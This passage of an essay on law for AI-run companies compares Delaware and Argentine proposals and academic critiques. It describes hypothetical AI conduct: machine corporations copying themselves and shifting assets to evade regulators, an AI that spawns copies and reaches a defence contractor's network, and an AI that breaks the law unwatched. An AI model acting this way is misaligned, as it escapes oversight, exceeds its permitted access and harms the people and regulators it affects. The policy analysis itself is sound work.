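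This is a good argument when nobody can find the people behind an agent. If an anonymous program takes deposits for translations and goes offline without delivering them, its customers have no one to sue. They would be better off dealing with a registered company that had to hold $100,000 in cash. But anonymous operators are the least likely to apply for a trial that requires them to name themselves.

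When the people behind an agent are known, the victim already has someone to sue. If an agent signs a bad contract for the translator today, the client can sue her or her company. A California law in force since January 2026, which Markovic describes, makes such claims easier because a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm on its own. Putting the agent in a separate company could therefore replace a richer defendant with a poorer one. Delaware's capital rules reduce that risk, but Argentina's article on automated companies has nothing similar.

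Lawyers also worry about how to attribute will and responsibility, and how to prove them, when a business no longer has human operators. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) calls this the most delicate legal point in Argentina's bill. Delaware's presumptions about knowledge and intent at least offer an answer, whereas Argentina's article only settles whose assets are liable.

### Nobody to imprison

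The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. According to The Next Web, Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. This example does not fully support his objection, because human beings ran that company and were still not held back. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Neither Delaware's draft nor Argentina's bill gives AI agents general legal personality, though Delaware's extends the word "person" to cover an agent when it acts as manager.

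Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, develop the objection in more detail. They call AI-run companies "machine corporations". According to Markovic's summary of their paper, the worst penalty such a company can face is a fine or dissolution, because it has no person a court can imprison.

Suppose an illegal practice earns $1 million, regulators have a one-in-ten chance of catching it, and the fine is $5 million. The expected fine is $500,000, so an AI that weighs only money goes ahead. A human manager faces the same expected fine but also a one-in-ten chance of prison. To deter the AI, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, and the company would have to be able to pay it. If the company holds only $200,000, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000.

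Hoel and Aguirre also think these companies could copy themselves. They imagine thousands of them registered in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and trading in America or Europe. If a regulator pursued one, the group would challenge the regulator in court and move that company's assets to existing or new sister companies. People already do this with shell companies, but they need directors, accountants and time, whereas the same software could run every copy.

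Copying a company would be slow in Delaware's trial, because every test needs a separate application and every AIC needs new capital. It could be quicker in Argentina, where the government's bill would let a single-member company own another single-member company. The registry would also have to register the simplest type of share company within 24 hours if its papers were in order. A human would still have to sign the papers, but the same person could sign for many companies.

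At least four American states have banned legal personhood for AI. Hoel and Aguirre think these bans offer little protection, because a machine corporation is an ordinary company run by software. Geoffrey Lee's company was a legal person regardless of who flew its aeroplane, and it would have remained one under a ban on personhood for autopilots.

Their main remedy, which is close to Pagano's, is that every company should have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national register showing which human supervises each AI agent, and would forbid AI systems from reasoning in forms that people cannot follow. They admit that they have not solved the problem of people who are paid to act as the responsible human. Pagano's bill has the same weakness, because a company could pay someone to take the post who has no savings and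 might understand very little of what the agents do. The threat of prison would still give the stand-in a reason to ask questions, if prosecutors could show that the stand-in had ignored something obvious.

People could still go to prison under the government proposals. Delaware's criminal law would apply in full to a company that took part in the trial, and people who used an AIC to commit fraud could be prosecuted like anyone else. The gap that Hoel and Aguirre describe is widest when an agent breaks the law though nobody asked it to, and nobody was watching closely enough to know.

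### Punishing the company instead

Arbel and colleagues think that the law will have to influence AI agents directly, because their owners cannot watch everything they do. That requires a way to tell which agent did what. They imagine someone who asks an AI to speed up their home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one can say whether the original AI and its copies count as one culprit or eighteen.

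Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An AI agent would need a secure digital certificate to sign a contract or spend money in the company's name. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $500 on advertising. Every valid act could then be traced to an identifiable owner. The proposal's term for this is "thin" identity.

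"Thick" identity means picking out an agent that lasts, has coherent goals and can respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become such agents. Whatever an AI wants, it needs computing power and money, and the A-corp holds both. Its manager therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to check on them. An A-corp that shares control with the wrong agents will waste its resources and eventually fail. The survivors should respond to fines, because a fine takes away resources their managers need.

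In this account, the law deals with one company, however many agents hold permissions, so there is no legal need to decide how many workers a group of copies contains. The manager has to divide and supervise the work, and Arbel and colleagues expect managers that do this badly to lose out to competitors. Of these proposals, only theirs relies on the company having a working internal organisation, though it does not make this a condition of registering.

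The proposal partly answers Hoel and Aguirre, since a company with nobody to imprison can still be deterred if whoever runs it tries to protect its assets. It also includes part of their remedy, because each A-corp must have identifiable human owners. But it depends on AI managers looking after their company's money, and the evidence on that is mixed. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss despite a warning that it could go bankrupt, but newer models have been more careful. Competition would eventually drive an A-corp as careless as Claudius out of business, but one that makes money by breaking the law can survive as long as nobody catches it.
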